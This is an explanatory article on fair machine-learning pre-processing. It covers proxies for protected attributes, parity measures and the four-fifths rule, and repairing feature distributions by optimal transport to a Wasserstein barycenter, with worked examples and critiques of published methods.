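# Fair data pre-processing by transporting each group to a Wasserstein barycenter

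## Fairness, group distributions and optimal transport

Fair data pre-processing alters a data set before anyone trains a model on it, so that the model's decisions will not depend on a protected attribute such as sex or race. One method, repair by Wasserstein barycenter, takes the distribution of the features within each group, finds a single distribution as close as possible to all of them, and moves every group onto it with the least total displacement. The method uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that grew out of a question Gaspard Monge posed in 1781 about how to turn one pile of earth into another with the least work.

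### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Deleting the column that records sex often fails to stop a model from discriminating by sex, because other columns carry the same information. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) showed this with German résumés in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*. They paired each of 30 anonymous job-matching profiles with 40 names, half male and half female, and had language models write a résumé for every pair, so the male and female versions were based on the same qualifications. They then removed names and contact details, replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones, and trained a simple classifier on word frequencies to predict the sex of the missing name. Its accuracy was 0.825 on ChatGPT's résumés and 0.877 on Gemini's, compared with 0.5 for blind guessing.

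Much of the gender signal came from one harmless word, *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral German term for a specialist. The language models used it more often for applicants with female names and used near-synonyms more often for those with male names. Few people would have put *Fachkraft* on a list of words to delete. The names also varied by ethnicity (German or Turkish), but predictions of ethnicity stayed close to chance, so leakage should be measured case by case.

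Weak clues can also combine to reveal an applicant's sex and ethnicity. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Language models inferred the applicant's sex with F1 scores (a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1) between 0.911 and 0.980, and ethnicity with scores between 0.925 and 0.997. When the researchers added the clues one kind at a time for one model, Gemini 3 Flash, its F1 for sex was 0.474 with languages alone, no better than with no clues. It rose to 0.774 with activities, 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies. In the hiring results across 18 models, résumés with the markers of Chinese men most often ranked first, and those with Indian or Malay markers tended to rank last. The F1 scores overstate how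 well models could infer sex and ethnicity from ordinary résumés, because the researchers deliberately added stereotyped clues.

The problem is milder in lending data. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) reports predicting applicants' gender from the other credit features with an AUC of up to 0.65. (AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.) Age was the strongest predictor, followed by marital status, but the credit limit and the latest bill, two of the most useful features for scoring credit, were also predictive. A lender who deleted every feature that helps predict gender would therefore lose much of the information the score depends on.

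Practitioners call deleting the protected attribute "fairness through unawareness", and they use the term "proxies" for features that still reveal the group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) attributes the strategy's failure to the remaining features, which also encode the protected attribute, alone or in combination. Amazon had this problem with an experimental recruiting tool. According to the Oman Observer's *Amazon scraps gender-biased secret AI recruiting tool*, the tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers neutralised those terms but had no guarantee that others would not have the same effect, and the company eventually disbanded the team.

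Discrimination is possible only if the group can be recovered, and barycenter repair aims to prevent that recovery. As Leininger and colleagues point out, being able to recover the group does not prove that anyone suffers discrimination.

### The data and the measures of fairness

Each person in the data has three entries. X is the list of d numerical features, such as income, years of work and test scores. S is the protected attribute, which in most of what follows is 0 for the disadvantaged group and 1 for the other. Y is the true label, such as whether a borrower repaid, with 1 for the good outcome. A downstream classifier g is any model later applied to the features, and it returns a decision g(X), with 1 for the favourable decision. The group distributions μ₀ and μ₁ are the distributions of X among people with S = 0 and S = 1, respectively.

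Statistical parity holds when both groups receive the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(g(X) = 1 | S = 0) = P(g(X) = 1 | S = 1)

Exact equality is rare in practice, so auditors measure how far a classifier falls short of it. The disparate impact ratio divides the left side by the right:

DI = P(g(X) = 1 | S = 0) / P(g(X) = 1 | S = 1)

If a bank approves 30 of every 100 women and 50 of every 100 men, the ratio of the two approval rates is 0.6. The four-fifths rule, used in the US, sets the threshold at 0.8, which this bank would reach by approving 40 of every 100 women. A ratio below the threshold is a warning sign, but an employer can still justify it by showing that the selection procedure is job-related, and chance alone can produce a low ratio in a small pool of applicants.

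The rule dates back to 1971, when California's Fair Employment Practice Commission used it, according to *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020). Four federal agencies wrote it into their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department found the guidelines' disparate impact framework inconsistent with Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, and the government's personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind its part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027, though the National Law Review noted that other agencies could continue to apply them. Research on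 fair machine learning still commonly uses 0.8 as a benchmark.

Statistical parity does not depend on the true label Y. Its main alternative, equality of odds, requires that people with the same true label have the same chance of a favourable decision in either group. The two criteria conflict whenever the groups have different rates of true labels and the classifier is better than chance. Suppose that 60% of one group and 80% of the other would repay a loan, and that a classifier approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups. It satisfies equality of odds but approves 62% of the first group and 76% of the second, which violates parity and gives a ratio of about 0.82. Under equality of odds, the gap in approval rates between groups equals the gap in repayment rates times the difference between the approval rates for those who would and would not repay,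 here 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.

Barycenter repair of the features aims at parity, a choice that needs justification. The 2020 review finds parity suitable when the recorded features are distorted versions of unobserved fair features, and equality of odds better suited to cases with reliable true labels.

Pre-processing changes the data before training; in-processing changes the training, usually with a penalty on unfair outcomes; and post-processing adjusts the trained model's outputs. Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, give practical reasons for pre-processing: a company may be unable or unwilling to alter its model, and the true labels may be too sensitive to release. Xu and Strohmer (2023), in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, add that data repaired once can be used for every later model, whereas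 an adjustment of outputs must be redone whenever the model changes.

### Two groups of two people

Suppose two applicants from each of two groups take a test. Group A scores 1 and 4, and group B scores 2 and 3, so both groups average 2.5. An employer who hires everyone above 3.5 takes half of group A and nobody from group B. If the cutoff drops to 1.5, the employer takes all of group B and half of group A. Groups with equal average scores can therefore have different hiring rates, and which group is worse off depends on the cutoff.

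Pairing each member of A with a member of B and moving both to their midpoint makes the groups alike. There are two possible pairings.

Pairing 1 with 2 and 4 with 3 gives midpoints 1.5 and 3.5, so both groups become {1.5, 3.5}. The squared gap in each pair is 1, so the average cost is 1.

Matching 1 with 3 and 4 with 2 gives midpoints 2 and 3, so both groups become {2, 3}. Both squared gaps are 4, so the average transport cost is 4.

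Both matchings give the two groups identical scores, so no cutoff can favour one group over the other. One matching moves everybody by half a point. The other moves everybody by a full point and reverses the order of group B, so the applicant who scored 3 ends up at 2 and the one who scored 2 ends up at 3. Parity alone allows this reversal, but requiring the scores to move as little as possible rules it out.

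### Distance, plans and maps

A transport plan generalises the matching. It is a table of how much of each source point goes to each target point, and it may split a point between several targets. In the small case each score holds half of its group, so every row and every column of the table must add up to 1/2. That leaves one free number, p, between 0 and 1:

| | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| from 1 | p/2 | (1 − p)/2 |
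| from 4 | (1 − p)/2 | p/2 |

The average cost of this plan is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p. It is smallest at p = 1, the matching with average cost 1, so splitting people up does not lower the cost here.

For general distributions μ and ν, a plan γ is a joint distribution of pairs (x, y) in which x on its own follows μ and y on its own follows ν. Write Π(μ, ν) for the set of all such plans. The Wasserstein distance W₂ is the square root of the least average squared displacement:

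W₂(μ, ν)² = min over γ in Π(μ, ν) of ∫ ‖x − y‖² dγ(x, y)

For the two groups above, W₂ = 1. This distance measures how far people have to move, not how easily an observer could tell the groups apart. Scores of {1, 4} and {2, 3} have no value in common, so an observer could separate the groups perfectly. The same would be true if the second group had scored {1.01, 4.01}, even though W₂ would then be only 0.01. In the 2018 paper, Del Barrio and colleagues grant that total variation distance, which measures separability, is more natural for fairness, but they use W₂ because total variation is hard to compute with.

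A transport map T is a plan that moves all the mass at each point x to a single point T(x). It turns μ into ν, which means that for any set of values E, the share of ν inside E equals the share of μ that T sends into E. In the example, T(1) = 2 and T(4) = 3. A map does not always exist. If group B had three members, each would hold a third of the group's mass, and moving two halves whole cannot produce thirds. Between finite samples, no map exists whenever the target has more points than the source.

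Under Brenier's theorem, there is exactly one optimal plan, and it is a map, if the source distribution μ has a density and both distributions have finite variance. Having a density implies that μ puts no positive probability on any single point or thin surface. The target needs no density. The map is the gradient of a convex function φ, so T(x) = ∇φ(x). Yann Brenier published the theorem in 1991, and Juan Cuesta-Albertos and Carlos Matrán had independently proved a similar result in 1989.

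The convex form has a consequence that matters for fairness. For any two people x and x′ in the same group,

(T(x) − T(x′)) · (x − x′) ≥ 0

With one feature, this means that T never reverses the order of two people, so the swap inside group B could not happen. With several features, the guarantee is weaker, because a person may drop below another on one feature as long as the other features offset this.

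### The barycenter

The midpoints in the example form the barycenter of the two groups. Let π₀ and π₁ be weights that add up to 1, normally each group's share of the population. The Wasserstein barycenter μ_B is the distribution ν that makes the weighted average squared distance to the groups as small as possible:

μ_B = the ν that minimises π₀ W₂(μ₀, ν)² + π₁ W₂(μ₁, ν)²

With more than two groups, the sum has more terms. Martial Agueh and Guillaume Carlier introduced the Wasserstein barycenter in 2011 and gave conditions under which a minimiser exists and is unique. Xu and Strohmer compare it to averaging a set of points, with a distribution in place of each point.

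The Wasserstein barycenter of the groups differs from their pooled distribution. Pooling {1, 4} and {2, 3} gives {1, 2, 3, 4}, while their barycenter under equal weights is {1.5, 3.5}. Two bell curves of equal width centred on 40 and 60 pool into a curve with two humps if they are narrow. Their barycenter under equal weights is a single bell curve of the same width, centred on 50.

For two groups the barycenter costs no more to find than the optimal map between them. If T carries μ₀ to μ₁, then μ_B is the distribution of the weighted averages

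π₀ x + π₁ T(x), with x drawn from μ₀

The weights determine how far each group moves. Suppose that group A makes up three quarters of the applicants. The pair 1 and 2 then goes to 1.25, and the pair 4 and 3 goes to 3.75, so members of A move by 0.25 and members of B by 0.75. In general, when the weights are the population shares, each group moves a distance equal to the other group's share times W₂(μ₀, μ₁), so a minority of 10% moves nine times as far as the majority. These weights minimise the average squared displacement, which equals π₀π₁W₂(μ₀, μ₁)². A designer who objects to the minority moving further can set equal weights without losing parity, because any common target equalises the groups, but the average squared displacement will be larger. In the original example, with equal groups, the minimum is 0.25, whereas moving group B onto group A and leaving A unchanged would give 0.5.

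### The procedure

The whole repair takes four steps.

1. Split the training data by S and estimate the distribution of X in each group. The simplest estimate gives every one of a group's n people the same mass, 1/n.
2. Fix the weights and find the barycenter of the estimated distributions.
3. Compute one optimal map per group, T₀ from μ₀ to the barycenter and T₁ from μ₁ to the barycenter.
4. Replace each person's features X by X̃ = T₀(X) or T₁(X), according to the group, and hand on X̃ and Y, without S, to whoever trains the downstream classifier.

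Xu and Strohmer describe the same sequence for a model's outputs, starting with training the model and collecting its predictions for each group. Applying the sequence to the features gives X̃ the same distribution in both groups, so every classifier that uses only X̃ satisfies statistical parity. The same maps must be applied to new applicants' features before classification, which requires knowing each applicant's group.

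## Why equal input distributions hide the group from every classifier

Total repair gives the features X̃ the same distribution in both groups, and statistical parity for every downstream classifier then follows in one line. Let h be any function of the repaired features, whether its output is a decision, a score or a ranking. Pick any set E of possible outputs, and let h⁻¹(E) be the set of feature values whose output falls in E. Then

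P(h(X̃) ∈ E | S = 0) = P(X̃ ∈ h⁻¹(E) | S = 0) = P(X̃ ∈ h⁻¹(E) | S = 1) = P(h(X̃) ∈ E | S = 1)

The outer equalities follow from the definition of h⁻¹(E), and the middle one holds because X̃ has the same distribution in both groups. For a classifier g, taking h = g and E = {1} gives equal selection rates, so the disparate impact ratio is 1.

The proof holds however h was chosen, because training only picks a function, which then stays fixed when new applicants arrive. The trainer may use a deep network or a single cutoff, and may even know S for everyone in the training data and try to discriminate. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) calls such a user malicious, and calls a data representation adversarially fair if it is safe even in that user's hands. The proof also covers randomised classifiers, because a coin flip that ignores the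 group has the same distribution in both groups. It does not use the true label Y, so the same repair works for every prediction task.

### Guessing the group

Real repairs leave small differences between the groups, and the size of a difference matters only through what a classifier can do with it. Suppose someone uses a classifier g to guess S, reading g(X) = 1 as a guess that the person belongs to group 1. The balanced error rate is the average of the error rates in the two groups:

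BER(g) = ½ [P(g(X) = 0 | S = 1) + P(g(X) = 1 | S = 0)]

The balanced error rate averages the groups' error rates, so always guessing the larger group doesn't give a low error. If 90% of applicants are men, guessing "man" every time is wrong for only 10% of applicants, but its balanced error rate is 1/2, the same as guessing at random.

Now write a for the rate at which g selects the disadvantaged group and b for the rate at which it selects the other. The definition becomes

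BER(g) = ½ (1 − b + a) = ½ − ½ (b − a)

So the parity gap b − a and the balanced error rate determine each other. The bank that approves 30% of women and 50% of men has a gap of 0.2, and guessing sex from its decisions gives a balanced error rate of 0.4.

The best possible guess has the largest gap. If E is the set of feature values that g selects, then b − a = μ₁(E) − μ₀(E), and the largest value this difference can take over all sets E is the total variation distance TV between the two group distributions. Hence

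min over g of BER(g) = ½ (1 − TV)

Del Barrio and colleagues prove this with densities. If f₀ and f₁ are the two groups' densities, the best rule guesses group 1 wherever f₁ is at least as large as f₀, and its balanced error rate is half the area under the lower of the two curves. For two bell curves centred on 40 and 60, each with a standard deviation of 10, the best rule guesses group 1 when the score is at least 50. It is wrong for about 16% of each group, so TV is about 0.68. Moving both curves to 50 brings TV to 0 and the error to 1/2.

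Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, use the general form of this fact, which is that processing data can never increase the total variation distance between the groups' distributions. A downstream classifier's parity gap is therefore at most the total variation distance between the groups' input distributions.

### Small differences and rare outcomes

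A small gap can still produce a poor ratio. The disparate impact ratio is a/b, and it is at most 0.8 exactly when b is at least 1.25a, that is, when the gap is at least a/4. In terms of the balanced error rate, the condition is

BER(g) ≤ ½ − a/8

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) established this link between the four-fifths rule and the predictability of the group in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. The bank's error of 0.4 is below its threshold of 0.5 − 0.3/8 = 0.4625, which agrees with its ratio of 0.6 being below 0.8.

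Since b can exceed a by at most TV, every classifier that selects the disadvantaged group at rate a satisfies

DI(g) = a/b ≥ a/(a + TV) = 1/(1 + TV/a)

Suppose a repair leaves TV = 0.05. No classifier can then have a parity gap above five percentage points, but the guaranteed ratio depends heavily on the classifier's selection rate. The last column of the table gives the actual ratio for one benign case, in which the repair leaves two normal distributions 1.25 points apart, each with a standard deviation of 10, and the classifier selects everyone above a cutoff.

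| Selection rate a | Guaranteed ratio | Ratio for the shifted bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.74 |

The bound is a worst case, reached only when the leftover difference is concentrated among the people the classifier selects, for example when 5% of the advantaged group end up with scores that nobody in the disadvantaged group reaches. The shifted curves do much better than the bound at low selection rates, but they still fail the four-fifths rule when a is 0.02. To guarantee a ratio of 0.8, TV must be no more than a/4, which is 0.05 at a selection rate of 20% and 0.005 at a rate of 2%. A repair for a scarce job or scholarship therefore has to be much more exact than one for a routine loan.

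### Testing a data set

Nobody knows TV in advance, so Feldman and colleagues proposed estimating it indirectly. An auditor trains a classifier to predict S from the features, aiming for the lowest balanced error rate, and calculates the disadvantaged group's selection rate a from the data. If the classifier's error is above ½ − a/8, the auditor certifies the data as free of disparate impact. They used a support vector machine as the classifier and weighted its training errors so that both groups counted equally.

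They tried the test on exam results for 118 firefighters, 1,000 German credit records and 48,842 US census records from the Adult data set, using the original and 20 repaired versions of each data set. A few certified versions led to a ratio slightly below 0.8, but none fell far below it. However, they checked only the decisions of a logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a simple Bayesian model, so the experiment gives little evidence about stronger classifiers.

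The certificate also covers less than Feldman and colleagues state. They conclude that no classifier on certified data will have disparate impact, but the threshold depends on each classifier's selection rate, as del Barrio and colleagues' version of the theorem makes explicit. Take data with a = 0.2 and a lowest possible error of 0.48. The threshold is 0.475, so the data pass. But TV is 0.04, which allows a classifier that selects 2% of the disadvantaged group and 6% of the other, a ratio of one third. The certificate holds only for classifiers that select at least 20% of the disadvantaged group. Feldman and colleagues do point out that the threshold becomes useless as a approaches 0, and that a company could exploit this by interviewing many disadvantaged applicants it has no intention of hiring, which lowers a and makes discrimination harder to detect.

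A more basic difficulty is that the test assumes the best possible predictor of S. A trained predictor's error can't be lower than the minimum, so a low error proves that the group is recoverable, but a high error may only mean that the predictor was poor. In the small hiring example with groups {1, 4} and {2, 3}, a logistic regression on the score does no better than chance because the two groups are symmetric around the same average, but the rule "between 1.5 and 3.5" identifies every member of the second group.

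In adversarial training, one model learns a representation while another tries to recover the protected attribute from it. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that a separate logistic regression, fitted after such training, still recovered considerable information about the attributes. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warned that users with more powerful models than the data's producer might recover the group. Barycenter repair does not train against an adversary, so its guarantee, when the repair is exact, holds against an adversary of any strength, although an audit of an imperfect repair still depends on the strength of the adversary used.

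*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial way around the problem. It uses a decision tree to sort people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation. The best guess of a person's group is then whichever group has the larger share of its members in that cell, so there is no need to train a predictor. Counting members and allowing for sampling error gives an upper bound on the parity gap of any downstream classifier, but the method discards all differences between people in the same cell.

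*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the trained predictor but evaluates it on held-out data. The method releases a representation only if a confidence bound on the parity gap is below a limit the user chose. With the confidence level set at 90%, the gap stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs on three data sets. Most of the six earlier methods tested exceeded their limits more often, even after meeting them on validation data. Luo and colleagues also found the *FARE* bounds loose, often several times the intended limit. Their own guarantee still assumes a near-optimal predictor. The held-out test does not depend on how the representation was built, so an auditor could apply it to transported data too.

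### Inputs and populations outside the guarantee

The proof requires every input of the classifier to be part of X̃. If the model also receives S, the distribution of (X̃, S) differs between the groups, and the proof no longer limits how differently the model treats them. Xu and Strohmer warn that ordinary training can unintentionally lead to such unequal treatment, because the labels themselves may depend on S. In their extreme example, the label is a multiple of the protected attribute, so a perfect model that receives X̃ and S returns that multiple of S, however thoroughly the features were repaired. They propose transporting the labels as well. A model that receives only X̃ satisfies parity even when it learns from such labels.

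Adding one unrepaired feature can also undo the guarantee. Del Barrio and colleagues' method works only on numerical features, so they trained their classifiers for the Adult data on five numerical columns and left out all eight categorical ones. A lender who put occupation or marital status back in would lose the guarantee. Even if the added feature has the same distribution in both groups, it may be related to X̃ differently in each, and the combination would then reveal information about S.

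The guarantee also requires the population to stay the same. Suppose the repair moves women's scores up by 10 and men's down by 10, because the averages were 40 and 60. At another branch women average 45, and the same maps give them an average of 55 against the men's 50. Lechner and colleagues prove more generally that the only classifiers that satisfy parity for every possible population are those that give everyone the same decision. They accept that parity is achievable when the designer knows the population, but they also call the search for fair representations "basically a futile effort", which is too strong for a designer who can refit the maps on current applicants. The harm comes from changes in the features within a group. Changing only the group sizes does no harm, because parity compares rates within each group. One of their illustrations is therefore misleading, because it contrasts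 a training set of 10,000 and 20,000 people from two groups with a bank branch that has 80 and 37 applicants.

### Unequal error rates

Parity fixes how many people each group has selected, and says nothing about whether they are the right people. Let p₀ and p₁ be the base rates, the shares of each group with Y = 1, and suppose a classifier selects the same share r of both. In group s it must be wrong for at least |pₛ − r| of the people, since it selects r of them and pₛ have the good label. Adding the two groups gives Zhao and Gordon's lower bound:

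error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

In the Adult data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000 a year. A classifier that satisfies parity and is perfect for men must also select 31.0% of women, so it wrongly selects at least 19.7 of every 100 women. This is a false positive rate of at least 22% among the women who earned less, compared with zero for men. If the classifier is perfect for women instead, it selects 11.3% of men and misses at least 64% of the men who earned at least $50,000.

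Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to parity because it rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. They propose equality of odds, also called equalized odds, as the alternative. Both their objection and equality of odds assume reliable labels.

When base rates differ, no repair can deliver both equality of odds and equal selection rates, as in the earlier loan example, unless the classifier is useless and selects people with good and bad labels equally often. *Fair Representation* (2021) confirms that fair representations cannot avoid this conflict.

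Equal base rates remove the conflict, but error rates can still differ. Suppose half of each group would repay a loan, and a lender approves everyone above the median repaired score. In one group, 90% of those who would repay are above the median. In the other, 60% are, because the score predicts repayment less well there. The lender approves 50% of each group, but borrowers who would repay are four times as likely to be refused in the second group. Hardt and colleagues note that this can arise naturally when there is little training data for one group.

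Zhao and Gordon found the same separation between the two goals on the Adult data, though they used adversarial training instead of transport. As they strengthened the adversary, the parity gap between men and women fell from 0.189 to 0.028, while the difference between the groups' error rates fell only from 0.115 to 0.112.

Lechner and colleagues prove that a representation designed without the true labels for a task cannot guarantee equal error rates across groups (equality of odds). They also show that, outside trivial cases, one representation cannot guarantee equality of odds for two different tasks and still allow accurate predictions in both. A repair that equalises error rates for loans may therefore not do so for hiring.

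## Matching ranks one feature at a time

With a single numerical feature, the barycenter and the maps onto it have exact formulas, and fairness researchers used this case before they transported several features together. The method finds a person's rank within their own group and gives them the value at that rank in a common distribution. Feldman and colleagues compare this to a 1997 Texas law that admitted the top tenth of every high school class to the University of Texas, so students competed only against their classmates.

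### The formula

For a group s, let F_s(x) be the share of the group with a value of x or less. This is a person's rank on a scale from 0 to 1. The quantile function F_s⁻¹ runs the other way, from a rank to the value at that rank, so F_s⁻¹(0.5) is the group's median. The repaired value is

x̃ = F_B⁻¹(F_s(x))

where the quantile function of the barycenter is the weighted average of the groups' quantile functions:

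F_B⁻¹(u) = π₀ F₀⁻¹(u) + π₁ F₁⁻¹(u)

Del Barrio and colleagues give both formulas in their 2018 paper. They follow from the fact that, with one feature, the cheapest transport never reverses the order of two people. It must therefore pair people of equal rank, and the squared Wasserstein distance is the average squared gap between the two quantile functions:

W₂(μ₀, μ₁)² = ∫₀¹ (F₀⁻¹(u) − F₁⁻¹(u))² du

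The barycenter can then be found separately at each rank u by choosing the value v that minimises π₀(F₀⁻¹(u) − v)² + π₁(F₁⁻¹(u) − v)². This v is the weighted mean of the two groups' values at that rank. If there are no ties, the ranks in each group are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the repaired values have the same distribution in both groups.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate the repair with invented SAT scores. Women's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's with a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. If the two groups are weighted equally, the common distribution is normal with a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. Each score stays the same number of standard deviations from the mean. A woman who scored 750 and a man who scored 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both move to 475 + 2 × 75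 = 625. The figure caption places them at the 95th percentile, but two standard deviations above the mean is close to the 98th. The true 95th percentiles are about 714 for women and 482 for men, which both move to about 598.

If a university admitted everyone who scored above 600, it would take 31% of the women and almost none of the men using the original scores, but about 5% of each group using the repaired scores.

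### The median and the mean

At each rank, Feldman and colleagues took the median of the groups' values instead of the mean. They proved that the resulting distribution minimises the sum of the groups' W₁ distances to it. W₁, also called the earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance, unsquared, that values must move to turn one distribution into the other.

With two groups, the choice between the median and the mean hardly matters. Any value between the two groups' values minimises the sum of the distances to them, and the median of two numbers is by convention their midpoint, which is also the W₂ barycenter with equal weights. With three groups, the median and mean can differ. If the values at some rank are 400, 420 and 560, the median is 420 and the mean is 460, so the median doesn't move the middle group but moves the third group by 140 instead of 100.

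They also differ when the weights are unequal. Suppose three quarters of the SAT candidates are men. The W₂ barycenter then has a mean of 437.5 and a standard deviation of 62.5, and the scores of 750 and 500 both move to 562.5. Under W₁ with the same weights, the common distribution that requires the least weighted movement is the men's own, because moving the men's score at any rank by one point counts three times as much as moving the women's. The men's scores would not change, and the woman's 750 would drop to 500. Feldman and colleagues avoided this by giving every group the same weight.

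Hacker and Wiedemann (2017), in *A Continuous Framework for Fairness*, chose W₂ because, they argued, data lose their usefulness to a decision maker at an accelerating rate as they move away from the truth, so the penalty should grow with the square of the displacement. This assumption is plausible, but they did not test it. They then proved that, among all ways of moving the groups onto one common distribution, transport to the barycenter does best on two measures. The first is the decision maker's utility, which they defined as minus half the average squared displacement, so the result nearly follows from the definition. The second, more informative measure is how much the repair distorts the differences between members of the same group, which is zero when everyone in a group moves by the same amount.

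In their college example, group A's scores run from 0 to 0.5 and group B's from 0.5 to 1, with the same shape, and the college admits the top half of all applicants. With the raw scores, it admits everyone in B and nobody in A. The barycenter runs from 0.25 to 0.75, and with the repaired scores, the college admits the upper half of each group. The best applicant in A and the weakest in B both started at about 0.5, and they end up at 0.75 and 0.25. The repair preserves the order within each group, but the lower half of B, which had outscored all of A, now ranks below A's upper half. Hacker and Wiedemann regard this as the unavoidable drawback of group fairness and the reason affirmative action remains contentious. Whether the law allows an employer or a college to adjust scores by group this way is a separate question.

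### Experiments with separate repair

Feldman and colleagues tested their repair on the three data sets from their certification test. The first contained firefighters' promotion exam results from the US Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*, with race, in two categories, as the protected attribute. The protected attribute was age in the German credit data, split at 25, where an earlier study had found the most potential for discrimination, and sex in the Adult census data. They dropped unordered categorical features, converted ordered ones to integers, and repaired each remaining feature separately, in steps from no repair to total repair. Because the groups differed in size, they divided each feature into as many quantile buckets as the smallest group had members and used each bucket's median for everyone in it.

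They measured utility as one minus the balanced error rate in predicting the true label, so blind guessing scores 50%. They classified the credit and census data with a linear support vector machine, and the firefighters with the exam's own rule, a combined score of at least 70%. The disparate impact ratio was below 0.8 on all three original data sets, and repair raised it above 0.8 on each.

The loss of utility from total repair varied widely. On the Adult data, utility fell from about 74% to 72%. On the German data it fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than chance. That 22-point fall is too large to be explained by sampling error, which is only a few points for the German test set of about 330 people. Feldman and colleagues suspected that the difference was inherent in the labels of the data sets. They also noted that some loss of accuracy may be welcome if the original accuracy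 came from copying discriminatory decisions. The firefighter results are of little use for measuring the loss, because the "true" labels were the outcomes of the 70% rule on the unrepaired scores. The unrepaired data therefore had perfect utility by construction, and any change counted as a loss.

On the Adult data they also repaired for sex and race together, comparing white women, non-white men and non-white women separately with white men. The loss of utility was close to the larger of the losses from repairing for sex or race alone, rather than their sum. They attribute this partly to the size of the data set, which left enough people in each subgroup.

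At the same level of fairness, their repaired data also gave better accuracy than three earlier fairness methods on both the credit and the census data. Part of this advantage came from their logistic regression, which was already fairer and more accurate than the earlier study's before any repair, probably because they had weighted the two classes equally.

### Why separate repair fails

Feldman and colleagues proved that their repair hides the group completely, but only for a single feature. For data with several features, they repaired each one separately, and the proof doesn't apply.

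Suppose each person has two test scores, and each score follows the standard normal distribution in both groups. The correlation between the two scores is +0.8 in group 1 and −0.8 in group 0. Each feature taken alone has the same quantile function in both groups, so F_B⁻¹ equals F_s⁻¹ and the formula leaves every score unchanged (x̃ = x).

The groups are still easy to tell apart. For two standard normal scores with correlation ρ, the probability that they have the same sign is

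P(X₁X₂ > 0) = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

The product of the scores is positive with probability 0.795 in group 1 and 0.205 in group 0. Guessing group 1 whenever the product is positive is therefore right about 79.5% of the time in each group. No rule does better, because the ratio of the two densities depends only on the product. The total variation distance between the repaired groups is 0.59, the same as before the repair.

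A classifier can discriminate by adding the scores instead of multiplying them. For example, an employer might hire everyone whose two scores total more than 2. The total has a standard deviation of 1.90 in group 1 and 0.63 in group 0, so the employer would hire 14.6% of group 1 but less than 0.1% of group 0. An auditor who compared the groups on each test separately would find no difference.

Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, produced a milder version of this failure by simulating 10,000 people from two groups, each with a continuous feature and a count. The count rose steeply with the continuous feature in one group and hardly at all in the other. A linear regression on the unadjusted features gave very different predictions for the two groups. Adjusting each feature separately narrowed the difference, but the predictions for the first group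 still had a much longer upper tail. Only an adjustment that accounted for the relation between the features brought the two distributions of predictions together.

### Adjusting features in a chain

Johndrow and Lum's own method still works on one feature at a time, but each step takes account of the steps before it. Let G_j be the distribution of the j-th feature in the whole population. The first feature gets the usual treatment:

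X̃₁ = G₁⁻¹(F(X₁ | S))

The second feature of each person is then ranked only against members of the same group who have the same adjusted first feature:

X̃₂ = G₂⁻¹(F(X₂ | S, X̃₁))

The third feature is ranked among people who match on S, X̃₁ and X̃₂, and so on. At each step the ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 within every set of matching people, so the new feature carries no information about the group or the features before it. Multiplying the conditional distributions shows that the whole list X̃ is independent of S.

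In the example with opposite correlations, the first score stays as it is and the second becomes (X₂ − ρX₁)/0.6, where ρ is +0.8 in group 1 and −0.8 in group 0. The two scores are then uncorrelated standard normals in both groups, so the product rule and the hiring rule both stop working. However, some people's scores change drastically. Someone in group 1 who scores 1 on both tests gets a second score of 0.33, while someone in group 0 with the same scores gets 3, because in that group a good first score usually goes with a poor second one.

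This repair has drawbacks that the barycenter avoids. It makes the adjusted features independent of one another and of the group, so it destroys relations between features that hold in both groups. The outcome also depends on the order of the features, which Johndrow and Lum call arbitrary. In the example, starting with the second test would have left its scores unchanged and altered those of the first. The average squared displacement there is 0.8, twice that of the optimal map that moves both scores together.

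Johndrow and Lum used the pooled distribution of each feature as the target instead of a barycenter. They argued that the target matters little because any common target with enough distinct values gives the same repaired ranks, and models such as random forests depend only on ranks. The choice still matters for models that use the size of the differences between people's feature values.

Johndrow and Lum also dealt with ties, which simple rank matching can't handle. Suppose that 30% of one group and 50% of another, equally large, have a degree. If a rule gives all degree holders in a group one value and everyone else in it another, the groups will still be split 30/70 and 50/50. Johndrow and Lum broke the ties by giving each person a random rank from the range that their value covers. In this example the pooled share is 40%, so the adjusted data give a degree to one in seven people without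 one in the first group and remove it from one in five degree holders in the second. They made 50 randomised data sets and averaged the results so that no one's prediction depended on a single draw.

### Predicting rearrest

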